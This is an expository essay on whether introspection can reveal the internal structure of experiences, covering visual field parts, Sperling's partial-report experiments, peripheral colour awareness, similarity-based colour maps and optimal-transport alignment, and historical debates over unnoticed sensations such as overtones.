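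Comolatti and colleagues think that time is harder to analyse than space because attention moves at a limited speed, and a moment may be over before attention reaches it. They still consider time's basic structure easier to introspect than that of a chord, a colour or a smell. The notes of a chord arrive together, so the listener cannot separate them by place or by order. Grasso and colleagues similarly think that colours would all be superimposed, rather like odours, if people did not experience them as laid out in space. This fits the experiments with odour mixtures, in which people could hardly identify more than three or four components, though they would have no such trouble with a dozen coloured patches in a row.

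Brain damage provides evidence that felt space has parts, and this evidence does not depend on anyone's attention. People with extensive damage to the visual areas on one side of the brain lose sight of everything on the opposite side but keep the other half of their visual field. Half a visual field can therefore occur without the rest, so it passes Jakab's test that a constituent must be able to stand alone. The same patients also illustrate the weakness of introspection. Haun and Tononi report that these patients are typically unaware of their loss, because the missing side is absent from their experience rather than dark or empty.

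The parts of a visual field also occur together in one experience, which distinguishes them from neighbouring colours on a colour map. Someone who sees a whole page also sees its left half, but someone who sees only red does not also see orange, although the two are close on the map.

### Whether people observe this structure or read it in from geometry

Haun and Tononi's analysis looks much like mathematics. In mereology, the formal study of parts and wholes, one region can be part of another, contain it, coincide with it, partly overlap it or lie apart from it. The spots they describe can be related in the same five ways. A sceptic might suspect that Haun and Tononi learned these relations from mathematics and then found them in the night sky, just as Schwitzgebel, after reading what observers usually see in Titchener's line drawings, came to have the same impressions.

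Haun and Tononi think that geometry resembles the experience of space because the people who invented it had to base it on that experience. They suggest that even the ideas of union and intersection in set theory may have come from this experience.

The resemblance fits both explanations, so it is more useful to ask which claims a person can check by introspection. She can check that one word lies inside a line of print, or that two regions overlap, but not that every spot is the overlap of two others, because she can examine only a few spots and must generalise to the rest. Haun and Tononi accept a similar limit. Attending to a region brings out a whole group of spots inside it, and they think it may be nearly impossible to single out one spot or relation by introspection. They infer that the structure continues down to individual spots because this best explains what people can notice.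 They also consider Titchener's hope of isolating the atoms of experience by introspection "likely to be ill-posed".

Attending to a region makes it stand out at the expense of the rest, so a person who examines her visual field also changes it a little. Haun and Tononi also infer that every spot is in its place when nobody is attending to it. Although this remains an inference, it is more plausible for space than for the notes of a chord, since nobody has the impression that the left side of a page comes into being when she attends to it.

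People also cannot tell from their experience which relations to treat as basic. Haun and Tononi allow that a different but equivalent set might describe extendedness just as well. The two ways of defining the distance between "cat" and "dog" are not even equivalent, and a theorist has to decide which better captures what people mean when they say that words look far apart.

Researchers also disagree about the geometry of visual experience. Haun and Tononi list proposals that it is Euclidean (the geometry of a flat sheet), spherical or hyperbolic, or that it varies with attention, the task and the objects in view. They leave open whether felt space has two dimensions, three or something in between. If people could observe the geometry of their experience directly, these questions should be easy to settle. In all the proposals, though, regions contain and overlap one another, which is the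 part of the analysis a person can most easily confirm.

At least one feature of felt space does not seem to come from the objects people look at. A page has edges with a table beyond them. The visual field is also limited, since nobody sees what is behind her head, but it does not appear to have an edge with something beyond it. Haun and Tononi's definition of a boundary explains this, because there are no spots outside the field to overlap it. Someone describing only the page would have no reason to report a limited space without an edge.

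It is harder to decide whether the feeling of spread consists only of relations between regions. Haun and Tononi point out that James regarded extendedness as a primitive quality like pain. He could have accepted every region they pick out and still denied that the feeling consists of relations between them. Grasso and colleagues argue for the relations by imagining experiences without them. They suggest that a spot containing no others would feel like a point, and that space would feel fragmented if spots did not join. These suggestions are plausible, but nobody has reported having such an experience. Introspection supports these thought experiments only by showing that ordinary space has the relations in question.

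### Speckled hens and mosaics

Finding parts in an experience is easier than saying how many it has. The standard example in philosophy is the speckled hen. Someone who glances at a hen with 48 speckles in full view cannot tell whether they see 47 or 48. Roderick Chisholm published this example in 1942 and credited it to Gilbert Ryle, who had raised it with A. J. Ayer. The puzzle was awkward for philosophers such as Ayer who thought that a sensory experience has exactly the features it appears to have.

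Ayer's answer was that her experience contains many speckles but no definite number of them. In this respect, experience may be less like a photograph, in which anyone could count the speckles, than like a description, which can include the word "many" without giving a number. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* describes a similar proposal from vision science, that the visual system keeps a summary of what lies outside the centre of gaze and discards the fine detail. Such a system could register that a surface is speckled without registering each speckle.

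Chisholm concluded instead that people can be uncertain, and even wrong, about some features of their immediate experience. On this view, the first glance might have contained exactly 48 speckles even though the observer could not tell.

She cannot settle the matter by counting. Counting 48 speckles takes ten seconds or more, and people move their eyes three or four times a second, so she would need dozens of glances. She would learn how many speckles the hen has, but not how many she saw in the first glance, which would be long over.

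The observer cannot tell how many speckles the hen has because there are too many. If there were three, she would know at once, since most people can tell the number of items without counting when there are about four or fewer. She can also attend to any one of the 48 speckles. The hen therefore differs from red, in which observers cannot find even one part to attend to.

In *The Microstructure of Experience*, Lee uses a more demanding example to argue against the principle that anyone who introspects an experience is in a position to know which smaller experiences make it up. A viewer stares at the centre of a mosaic of many small coloured squares. Her experience consists of many local experiences of different areas of the mosaic, but she cannot say precisely which ones. While her gaze stays on the centre, she cannot say exactly how the top-left square looks, or whether its look changes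 slightly as her attention moves. She also could not distinguish her experience from the one she would have if some of the squares were slightly different.

Someone who agrees with Ayer could reply that the distant squares look indefinite, so the reader has only a vague impression of small coloured squares in that direction and is not missing any exact local experiences. This is a reasonable reply, but if her experience is definite at the centre and vague further out, she should be able to say where it becomes vague, and she still cannot do that precisely.

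Lee's example is therefore good evidence that people do not know the full structure of their visual experience. It is weaker evidence that the structure has hidden parts, because the reader can inspect any square by looking straight at it. Lee suspects that cases like this are on the borderline between what introspection can and cannot reach.

### Sperling's letters

People sometimes feel sure that they saw more than they can report. In an experiment published in 1960, George Sperling showed five observers a grid of letters, often three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. When he asked for all the letters, they could name only four or five, although they said they had seen more.

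Sperling then asked the observers to report only one row, which he indicated with a high, medium or low tone as soon as the letters vanished. They could name about three of its four letters. They did not know in advance which row the tone would indicate, so Sperling reasoned that about three letters must have been available in every row, or nine of the twelve. The advantage over reporting the whole display shrank as he delayed the tone, and after a second it had almost disappeared. When the observers tried to report every letter, they had been losing some while they named others.

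The philosopher Ned Block believes the observers' reports. He thinks they experienced the specific shapes of nearly all the letters, but could keep only a few in memory long enough to name them. Haun and Tononi hold the same general view of vision, and think it paradoxical to conclude that people experience little because they can report little.

Others think that the observers were mistaken about what they had experienced. Sid Kouider and his colleagues propose that the observers saw a few letters clearly and elsewhere saw only fragments, which they assumed were letters. On their account, the brain briefly stored more information about each row, and the tone brought some of it into experience. In a 2009 experiment, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Kouider put false letters into similar grids. The observers often still reported ordinary letters, which suggests that observers' confidence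 that they saw letters throughout the grid is not very reliable.

Ian Phillips has questioned the step from three letters in a row to nine in the grid. An event can affect how people experience something that happened slightly earlier, and Comolatti and colleagues cite such effects in hearing, speech and the perception of motion. If the tone affected how the letters looked, the observers had a different experience depending on which row the tone selected. The total for all the rows would then not describe any experience they had.

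Sperling's results show that the visual system held information about roughly nine letters for a fraction of a second. All of these interpretations are consistent with that, but they differ on how much of the information the observers experienced. Partial report cannot settle this, because the tone may reveal a letter that observers were already experiencing or may cause them to experience it. The same question arises when a listener attends to one note in a chord.

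### Colour away from the centre of gaze

People looking at hens or letter grids know they have missed some detail, but people who overestimate how clearly they see away from the centre of gaze do not. In a test Dennett suggested, a person draws a playing card without looking at it, holds it out to one side at arm's length, and slowly moves it inwards while looking straight ahead. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre it must come before they can tell its colour, suit and number.

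Schwitzgebel wrote in 2008 that most of the people he asked admitted their mistake after trying exercises like this. He regards the mistake as a serious failure of introspection, since they made it calmly, about an experience they were having at the time.

However, the test measures what people can identify, which may be a poor guide to how the card looks. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that peripheral vision preserves much useful information but loses what people need for many of the tasks researchers use to test it. Some of those tasks also require inherently difficult decisions, which may explain bad scores. *What is visible across the visual field?* adds that lower sensitivity away from the centre does not mean that peripheral vision cannot represent colour or sharpness as central vision does. The card may look coloured to someone who cannot yet say whether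 it is red or black.

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested awareness of colour without asking anyone to identify a particular object. Their 160 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Their only task was to look around five filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal or a street performance, for 20 seconds each. The last scene was in full colour for about seven seconds. Over the next five, the colour faded from everything except a circle around the point where the participant was looking, and the circle followed her gaze for the remaining eight seconds. The researchers then asked whether she had noticed anything.

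| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice (of 40) |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 30% |
| 17.5 degrees | 50% |
| 25 degrees | 65% |
| 32.5 degrees | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10 degrees is about 20 centimetres across at arm's length and covers less than 5 per cent of the visual field. Almost a third of the people in the group shown colour only inside that circle failed to notice that everything outside it was grey. Every participant could see the grey clearly once the researchers pointed it out, so the limits of the eye do not explain the failure. Many were astonished to have missed it.

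In a second experiment, 20 people knew about the change and watched for it, spreading their attention as widely as they could. The researchers adjusted the size of the coloured circle until each person detected the loss of colour about half the time. The circle's radius at that point averaged about 37.5 degrees, which covers less than a third of the normal visual field. Looking for the change helped a great deal but did not make people aware of the whole field.

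Discover's *How Much Color Do We Really See?* describes a similar, earlier finding by Michael Cohen, who used still pictures. He and a colleague left a small patch in the centre of a picture unchanged and either removed the colour from the rest or altered its hues, making a swimming pool red, for example. When people had to look for faces in the centre, 75 per cent missed the change. When they had to say whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, 40 per cent missed it. Altered hues were as hard to notice as missing colour.

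These results have several possible explanations, and not all of them count against introspection. Perhaps the participants never experienced much colour away from the centre, and people are wrong to think that their visual experience is colourful throughout. Or perhaps they experienced the colour and then lost it without noticing. *An embarrassment of richnesses* defends this possibility, arguing that failing to notice something does not entail failing to experience it. If someone's attention is too narrow for her to notice that the scene has turned grey, it may also be too narrow for her to notice that her experience has. She would then have been right that her experience was colourful, but would have missed a drastic change in it.

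A third possibility is that the participants went on experiencing colour where there was none, because memory or expectation supplied it. Their introspection would then have been accurate, and they would have been wrong only about the scene. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) reports an early study of the role of memory. Twelve people learned five scenes in virtual reality and later turned their heads towards a view that was grey outside a central circle. Before turning, half of them saw a neighbouring part of the scene and half saw a blank grey picture. Two of the six people in the first group noticed the loss of colour, and none in the second did. Each person had only one critical trial, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a reliable difference would show only that familiarity helps people detect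 missing colour, not that memory had been filling it in.

Whichever explanation is right, people are poor judges of whether they would notice a large change in what they see, which makes it more plausible that they could overlook a part of red. But differences between the studies weaken the comparison. Most of Cohen's participants were looking around a scene with no reason to think about colour, and they saw the grey as soon as someone told them about it. Titchener's observers looked straight at a patch of colour and searched it for parts over many trials, but found none.

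## What judgements of similarity add

Titchener's observers found no parts in an orange-red, but any of them could have said that it looked more like orange than like blue. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues base a research programme called Qualia Structure on such comparisons. They ask people how alike two experiences are, not what either is like on its own, and use the answers to draw a quality space.

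### From ratings to a map

In the simplest version, an experimenter shows two colours and asks how different they look, from 0 for the most similar to 7 for the most different. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, describe another version, in which people say which of two colours is closer to a third. Suppose someone rates every pair of four vivid colours and gives these answers, which are invented to keep the geometry simple:

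| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Yellow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Green | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

These colours do not fit on a line. If red is at 0 and yellow is at 5, green must be at 10, because it is 5 away from yellow and red is already at 0. But green is then 10 away from red instead of 7. The colours do fit on a flat sheet, at the corners of a square with sides of 5 and diagonals of about 7. Red is opposite green, and yellow is opposite blue.

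Adding more colours turns the square into a ring. Suppose she rates orange 3 from red, 3 from yellow, and 7 from both green and blue. The midpoint of the side between red and yellow is only 5.6 from green and blue, so orange must lie outside the square, beyond that side. Turquoise, purple and lime lie beyond the other three sides for the same reason, and greys end up near the middle.

Multidimensional scaling is a computer procedure that represents each quality as a point and moves the points until the distances between them fit a large set of similarity ratings as closely as possible. Hues come out in a ring, though that shape is not built into the procedure. The ring does not come from the light either, because wavelengths lie on a line from short to long.

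On a map of this kind, red is as far from pink as pink is from red, and going from one colour to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* that people's judgements of colours, faces and objects often break these rules. They therefore prefer to record the judgements as a network of arrows, in which the arrow from red to pink can have a different value from the arrow from pink to red.

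### Matching two people's maps without labels

Researchers who compare two people's ratings usually pair them by stimulus, matching one person's answers about a red disc with the other's answers about the same disc. This assumes that the disc gives both people corresponding experiences. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, remove the labels and use only the rated distances between colours to find the best-fitting pairing.

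Suppose orange replaces yellow in the set of four. Two people both rate red and orange as 3 apart, green and blue as 5 apart, red and blue as 5 apart, and the other three pairs as 7 apart. A researcher who cannot see the colour names tries to match the two people's maps. For each of the 24 possible ways to pair the colours, the researcher squares the difference between every distance on one map and the corresponding distance on the other, then adds up the squares.

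Only the correct pairing gives a total of 0, so the researcher can find it without knowing any names. Pairing red with orange, orange with green, green with blue and blue with red gives 24. Exchanging only red and orange gives 8, since they are close together on the map.

With 93 colours there are more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible pairings, too many to check. Kawakita and colleagues used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which lets a colour on one map correspond partly to several colours on the other. Imagine an equal pile of sand on every colour of the first map. The method looks for a way to move the sand so that every colour on the second map receives an equal pile, while making this quantity as small as possible:

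Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j on the first map, D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l on the second, and Γᵢₖ is the amount of sand that goes from i to k. The sum runs over all choices of i, j, k and l. If most of the sand from i goes to k and most from j goes to l, then i and j should be about as far apart as k and l. For the pairing that scored 24 above, the formula gives 3, because it counts each pair twice and each colour has a quarter of the sand.

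The method fails if the map is too regular. With the original set of red, yellow, green and blue, the researcher could rotate the square by a quarter turn and every distance would still fit. Eight of the 24 pairings give a total of 0, and further ratings of the same four colours would not help. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, found the same problem with hues spaced evenly round a circle, whether there were 6 or 72. The problem remained when the computer had sixty-four times as many attempts. Varying saturation and brightness helped, because the colours no longer formed a perfect ring.

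Their result bears on the philosophical puzzle of whether one person might see blue where another sees yellow, with all the other colours rearranged to match. If colours formed a perfect ring, such a person would give the same similarity ratings as everyone else. But Xu and Kanan found that people's judgements of nine evenly spaced hues were uneven enough for the method to recover the right pairing, since blues, for instance, can look darker than yellows. The ratings therefore count against a simple rotation of the colour circle, but not against a rearrangement that keeps every similarity between colours the same.

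### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita and colleagues recruited 488 people from the general population and 548 who described themselves as colour-blind. They removed people who failed attention checks or rated the same pairs too inconsistently. From the colour-blind group they also removed people who could read most of the numbers on plates designed to be hard to read with red–green colour blindness, and people they suspected of faking colour blindness. This left 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were probably red–green colour-blind.

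Each pair of colours appeared for a quarter of a second, and then the person rated how different the two colours were. There were 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time, taking 75 ratings from each person, and built one map from each group's ratings. They repeated each comparison with 20 random selections of people. The table gives the average share of colours for which the correct partner was the method's best match, or among its best three or five.

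| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

When the method missed the correct colour, it usually chose a close neighbour, much as red and orange could be swapped in the small example with little loss of fit. This is why the success rate for typical groups rises from 51 to 94 per cent when the correct colour only has to be among the best five matches.

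Comparing typical and colour-blind groups without the labels can reveal a difference in colour experience that a correlation might hide. In one example, the two groups' tables of distances had a correlation of 0.66, but the matching failed almost everywhere because reds and greens were close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the other.

*New Scientist* presented the research as "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* rejects this reading. Kawakita and colleagues do not make this claim. They regard matching colour maps as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not sufficient. They note that large language models can also produce a colour map that matches the typical human one, and they do not conclude that these models experience colour.

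The study also provides little evidence about any particular pair of people, because someone whose colours were arranged unusually would hardly affect an average of 128 people. Oizumi acknowledged in a University of Tokyo press release that the team could say nothing about individual differences, and the researchers estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers used fewer colours (58) and fitted a separate three-dimensional map to each participant. These maps predicted held-back judgements well, so smaller sets of colours may be a practical way to study individuals.

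### Children and other senses

Yusuke Moriguchi and his colleagues adapted the task for children who could not yet describe what they saw. Science Focus's *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say* reports that they showed nine colours to Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults. Participants rated how similar pairs of colours were on a four-point scale. The groups gave very similar answers, although about half of the three-year-olds did not finish. The researchers found small differences with age, which they took as signs that colour categories develop during childhood.

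Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything*, showed that careless answers could produce the same differences between children and adults. They randomised some of the adults' ratings, from 20 per cent for an imaginary three-year-old down to 5 per cent for a twelve-year-old, and added further noise that shrank with age. This reproduced the children's results. If most adults rate red and blue at one end of the scale, mistakes can only move the average towards the middle. This weakens the evidence that colour experience changes during childhood, but it does not affect the finding that children and adults broadly agree.

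Maps of other senses have different shapes. Researchers have drawn musical pitch as a helix, which rises from low notes to high ones and winds round so that notes an octave apart are near each other, and taste as a pyramid with four corners. Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, propose that such shapes come from symmetries in the way the brain encodes each sense. Shifting a hue far enough in one direction brings it back to where it started, but shifting a pitch upwards does not. This might explain why the maps differ, but the paper leaves open whether a quality is anything more than its relations.

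Smell has proved harder to map. In 1916 the psychologist Hans Henning arranged odours in a prism with six primary smells at its corners. According to Paßler and Doerig, he chose these based on descriptions that he and two collaborators made on a walk through a botanical garden. He then asked people to order unlabelled odours by similarity and found that the primaries tended to come at the ends of the order. But he had assumed from the start that there were six, and critics complained that he used few observers and no proper statistics. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions smell has.

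New maps may be most useful for smells and tastes, because people already know roughly how colours are arranged. Hendren and colleagues give the example that most people would find it hard to say in advance whether a dry red wine is closer to a sweet red or to a dry white. They also warn that ratings become harder to interpret as the experiences become more complex, since one person may compare two faces by shape and another by expression.

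### How much introspection a rating requires

People who rate how similar two colours are have to attend to how the colours look, so the method still relies on introspection. But the task is much easier, because they do not need words for what they see, months of training or a theory about what colours are made of, and they have little to remember. Hendren and colleagues describe this as a major advantage over their own method, which asks people to analyse a single experience.

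A rating may still reflect something besides the experience. Kawakita and colleagues accept that people might draw on what they know about colours, and the success of language models shows that this knowledge could be enough to produce a good map. But there is evidence that it was not the main influence, because colour-blind participants placed red and green close together, although they presumably knew that people call them very different. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, the colour-blind map also did not match the one from GPT-4, a language model, and the right colour was the top match in only 1 per cent of cases.

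Bosten and Franklin worry instead that colour ratings cannot isolate the processes responsible for how a colour feels. Signals at the early stages of vision predict the ratings well, and a change at any stage between the eye and the cortex could alter them. This is a strong objection to using a map to find those processes in the brain, but a weaker one to using it to describe how colours look, because the early signals may affect the ratings by affecting the experience.

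### Relations between qualities and parts within one

Lee-Youngzie and colleagues distinguish between describing how the parts of one experience fit together and describing how one experience compares with others. Similarity ratings provide only comparisons. The ratings of the first four colours, for example, fit several accounts of what a colour is made of. The next table shows two of these accounts, with numbers for the amounts of imaginary hidden ingredients.

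| Colour | Two ingredients | Four ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 1 | 3.5, 3.5, 0, 0 |
| Yellow | 6, 1 | 0, 3.5, 3.5, 0 |
| Green | 6, 6 | 0, 0, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Blue | 1, 6 | 3.5, 0, 0, 3.5 |

If we measure the difference between two colours as the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers, neighbouring colours are 5 apart and opposite colours 7 apart on both accounts. On the four-ingredient account, red is like yellow because they share an ingredient, while on the two-ingredient account they contain the same ingredients in different amounts. A defender of Locke can also say that the colours have no ingredients and are simply alike to these degrees. The person who gave the ratings cannot choose between these accounts by giving more ratings of the same kind.

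The ratings can rule out some proposals. If each colour consisted of a single ingredient found in none of the others, in equal amounts, all four would be equally far apart, and red would be as close to green as to yellow. Any proposed internal structure for red therefore has to explain why red resembles other colours to the degree it does, but many structures could do that.

Lee-Youngzie and colleagues hope to combine the two kinds of description. They would make one map for the left half of the visual field, another for the right half and another for the strip where the halves meet, and then ask whether these fit together into a map for the whole. This is a promising way to study how parts contribute to a larger experience, but it starts with parts that people can already find, and they can't find such parts in red.

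### Whether relations fix a quality completely

All this assumes that a quality might be more than its relations to other qualities. In *A relational approach to consciousness*, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021) argue that a full account of how an experience relates to all others would be enough to characterise it, even if nobody could describe it on its own. They rely on the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory, which studies things through the connections between them.

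A category consists of objects and arrows. Every object has an arrow to itself. An arrow from A to B and one from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C. The lemma implies that two objects are equivalent if their arrows to every object in the category correspond in a way that respects these combinations.

In one of Tsuchiya and Saigo's examples, the objects are the experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine, and an arrow between two of them means they are nearly indistinguishable in colour. Suppose the sunset and the crayon have arrows to exactly the same things. The sunset has an arrow to itself, so the crayon must have an arrow to the sunset too, which means the two are nearly indistinguishable. This argument is enough for such a simple category, but the general theorem also covers cases in which many different arrows connect the same two objects.

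They also apply the lemma to an illusion in which two squares of a drawn checkerboard are the same grey but one looks much darker. The two squares relate differently to the squares around them, so by the lemma they are not equivalent. After they painted four neighbouring squares white, Saigo saw the two greys as the same. Tsuchiya thought they looked much more alike but could still tell them apart.

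Titchener's observers moved through the spectrum in about 150 barely noticeable steps. If an arrow connects each hue to the next because the two are nearly indistinguishable, and arrows combine, then red also counts as nearly indistinguishable from green. Tsuchiya and Saigo recognize this problem and suggest using arrows that carry degrees of similarity, for which a version of the lemma also holds.

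A more serious limitation is that the lemma applies to every category, whatever its arrows mean. The sunset and the crayon come out as equivalent because the arrows represent only colour, although seeing a sunset is very different from seeing a crayon. Tsuchiya and Saigo could add arrows until every difference was represented, but they could not use the lemma to check whether they had finished. Someone who thinks that redness is more than its relations will say that they could never finish.

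The lemma also relies on the other objects already having identities. In the first table of ratings, red's row is 0, 5, 7, 5 and yellow's is 5, 0, 5, 7, so the two colours have different relations. But without the column names, each row is just one 0, two 5s and one 7, and the rows are indistinguishable. The full range of colours is less regular, so each colour can have its own place, but knowing that place still does not reveal what it is like to experience the colour.

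In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose someone claims only that there are four things and that some relation among them has the pattern in the table. Four coins would make this true, because anyone can define a relation that assigns 5 to some pairs of coins and 7 to the others. So the person is claiming only that there are at least four things.

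One way to answer Newman's objection is to specify that the relation is felt similarity. We can assign numbers to coins, but coins do not resemble one another in the way that experiences of colour do. This reply also fits what participants do when they rate how alike two colours look. However, it means the account is no longer purely relational, because felt similarity has to mean something that people know from their own experience, rather than something defined by its place in a pattern.

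Lyre, who regards experiences as strictly relational, answers a version of the problem that concerns the brain by appealing to spatial and temporal relations between neural events. These relations are physical, so nobody can invent them at will, but we still need an explanation of why they should amount to felt similarity. Paßler and Doerig point out that a pattern in the brain might resemble a colour map by accident, just as an ant's trail in the sand might look like Winston Churchill. They therefore also require that the rest of the brain uses the pattern, and that the pattern shapes people's ratings in a way that preserves the structure.

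Hendren and colleagues reply that each quality has an internal structure, from which its relations to other qualities follow. On this view, red is closer to orange than to blue because of what each colour is in itself. If they are right, the relations are not bare and Newman's objection fails. But the reply assumes that red has an internal structure, and the similarity ratings would be the same if it had none.

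## Whether an experience can have parts its owner cannot notice

Some philosophers think that an experience cannot have parts its owner is unable to notice, and that similarity ratings are therefore unnecessary for deciding whether red has an internal structure. If they are right, careful observers' failure to find parts in red comes close to proving that it has none. Nineteenth-century psychologists argued about this mostly in the case of tones, where they at least knew what had reached the ear.

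### The quarrel over unnoticed sensations

Helmholtz held that someone who hears a piano note as a single sound still has a sensation of each of the overtones that her ear separates, but does not notice the overtones individually. Stumpf thought the same about two tones that fuse. On their view, a listener who learns to hear an overtone notices a part of her experience that was already there.

Some people objected that Helmholtz's listeners only imagined the overtones, since he usually sounded the overtone alone first. He answered this well in *On the Analysis of Musical Tones by the Ear*, a chapter of his book on tone. A low C on the piano contains a high E as its fifth partial. Because of how pianos are tuned, the key for that E sounds slightly higher than the partial, about 659 hertz against 654 at modern pitch. Helmholtz reported that this difference is easy to hear, so the listener cannot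 be confusing the partial with her memory of the key.

Helmholtz also used the fact that a string does not produce its third partial when someone plucks it exactly a third of the way along, because that partial's vibration has a still point there. Listeners cannot hear the partial then, but they can when the player plucks a little to one side. If they were only imagining the partial, whether they heard it would be unlikely to depend on where the player plucked. By first touching thin strings to isolate each partial, Helmholtz could pick out partials up to the sixteenth, far more than Plomp's listeners managed.

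These controls show that a listener who reports an overtone is hearing it now, but they don't show what she heard before she learned to pick it out. The psychologist Johannes Lindworsky thought musical people had settled that question. Gustav Fechner had taken the fused sound for a sensation in its own right. Lindworsky ranked him among the less musical psychologists and pointed out that Helmholtz, Stumpf and musicians found several sensations in the sound. But Fechner may have described his own experience correctly, since a gifted listener's findings are evidence about Fechner's experience only if both hear the same thing.

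In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James collected ten arguments for unconscious mental states and replied to each. The one he found hardest to dismiss concerned discoveries such as hearing an overtone in a note for the first time. Someone who says a long "s" and then a long "z" keeps her mouth in much the same position but adds a hum from the larynx. The same hum distinguishes "d" from "t" and "b" from "p". Few people have noticed this, yet everyone can tell these consonants apart. According to the argument, then, people must have had a sensation of the hum all along and used it without singling it out.

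James replied that hearing "z" as one simple sound and hearing it as a hiss with a hum are two different sensations that merely stand for the same letter. He thought that a feeling exists only as it feels at the moment, so the earlier sensation could not have contained the later one in an unconscious form. He explained how people tell the consonants apart by appealing only to the brain. For example, an overtone in a friend's voice may help set off the brain process that brings the friend's name to mind, although the listener has no sensation of the overtone by itself.

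James also doubted that feelings could be parts of other feelings. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, none of them is conscious of the whole sentence. In the same way, a hundred feelings would remain a hundred feelings, and any feeling of the whole group would be a new one, the hundred-and-first. He thought things combine only by acting together on something else, as muscle fibres do when they pull on a single tendon. If feelings could mix, he added, psychologists could have found out in two minutes whether red and green feelings make a yellow one.

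James's students objected that the taste of lemonade is obviously composed of the tastes of lemon and sugar. He answered that the drink contains lemon and sugar, but its taste only resembles their tastes and does not contain them. Titchener, the other leading American introspector, thought he could find the sweet and the acid in the taste, so the two disagreed even about an example that most people would regard as easy.

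James's general argument has consequences that are hard to accept, though he accepted them. He held that a person has one undivided state of consciousness at a time, though it may be an awareness of many things. So seeing the left half of a page is not part of seeing the whole page, and when someone hears a chord while reading, hearing the chord is not part of her experience. Someone who lost half of her visual field would have a new and poorer experience, not what remained of the old one. This view is consistent, but the argument counts against noticed parts as much as unnoticed ones, so anyone who thinks that felt space has parts must already think the argument is mistaken.

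Stumpf had another argument, which does not depend on mixtures. Suppose an observer compares three grey papers, each very slightly darker than the one before. She may judge the first equal to the second and the second equal to the third, yet see that the first is lighter than the third. If the first two looked exactly alike, and so did the last two, the first and third would have to look alike. Stumpf concluded that neighbouring papers did look different to her, by an amount too small to notice.

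Koffka (1922) reports in *Perception* that Titchener and Ebbinghaus preferred to say that the nervous process has a kind of inertia, so that a slightly different paper produces exactly the same sensation. Koffka objected that inertia does not explain why, over many trials, observers sometimes judge the darker paper to be the lighter one. Hans Cornelius suggested instead that the second paper may look one way beside the first and another way beside the third. Observers can then judge that the first matches the second, the second matches the third, and the first differs from the third without contradiction.

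Cornelius's suggestion removes the contradiction when the observer sees the papers in pairs. It is less convincing when she sees all three together, because the surroundings are then the same for every comparison. He would have to say that the papers' look changes as her attention moves from one pair to another, and he did give attention that role. Stumpf's argument therefore makes it plausible that some differences in how things look are too small to notice, though such a difference between two greys is not a hidden part of either.

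In 1913 Wolfgang Köhler, who had taken his doctorate under Stumpf four years earlier, argued in "On Unnoticed Sensations and Errors of Judgment" that nobody could test his teacher's idea. Martinelli (2015), in *Wolfgang Köhler on facts and values*, connects this criticism with Köhler's rejection of the constancy hypothesis, and adds that Stumpf continued to support Köhler's career.

The constancy hypothesis is the assumption that a given stimulus, acting on the same place in a normal sense organ, always produces the same sensation. Sundqvist (2007), in *The Gestalt according to the Berlin School*, describes how it led even psychologists who wanted to rely on observation to distinguish what appears to a person from what her mind really contains. If an overtone reaches the ear and the listener reports nothing, the hypothesis implies that she had a sensation and failed to notice it. Koffka described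 attention as the "scapegoat" in such explanations. Psychologists invoked it whenever the expected sensation was not observed, but had no laws of attention to predict when this would happen.

Koffka recommended returning to what the observer experiences. Someone who judges two grey squares equal may see one even grey oblong with a thin line across it. If she judges them unequal, she may see a pair of steps from dark to light. Neither case requires two separate sensations followed by a judgement that may miss the difference between them.

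Köhler's complaint is fair against anyone who infers unnoticed sensations from the stimulus alone, because they can explain any report. If a listener hears the overtone, they can count that as confirmation, and if she does not, they can say she failed to notice it. But James's view is just as hard to refute. If a listener hears the overtone only after practice, James can say that practice gave her a new sensation. The difficulty of testing favours neither side and is a reason to look for other evidence.

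### The guitar string

Dennett describes an experiment that anyone with a guitar can repeat. A listener first plucks the open lowest string, and many people hear one indivisible guitar sound. She then plucks it again while lightly touching it at the twelfth fret, halfway along the string, which produces a purer note an octave higher. When she plucks the open string again, she can hear that higher note within the sound as clearly as a note in a chord.

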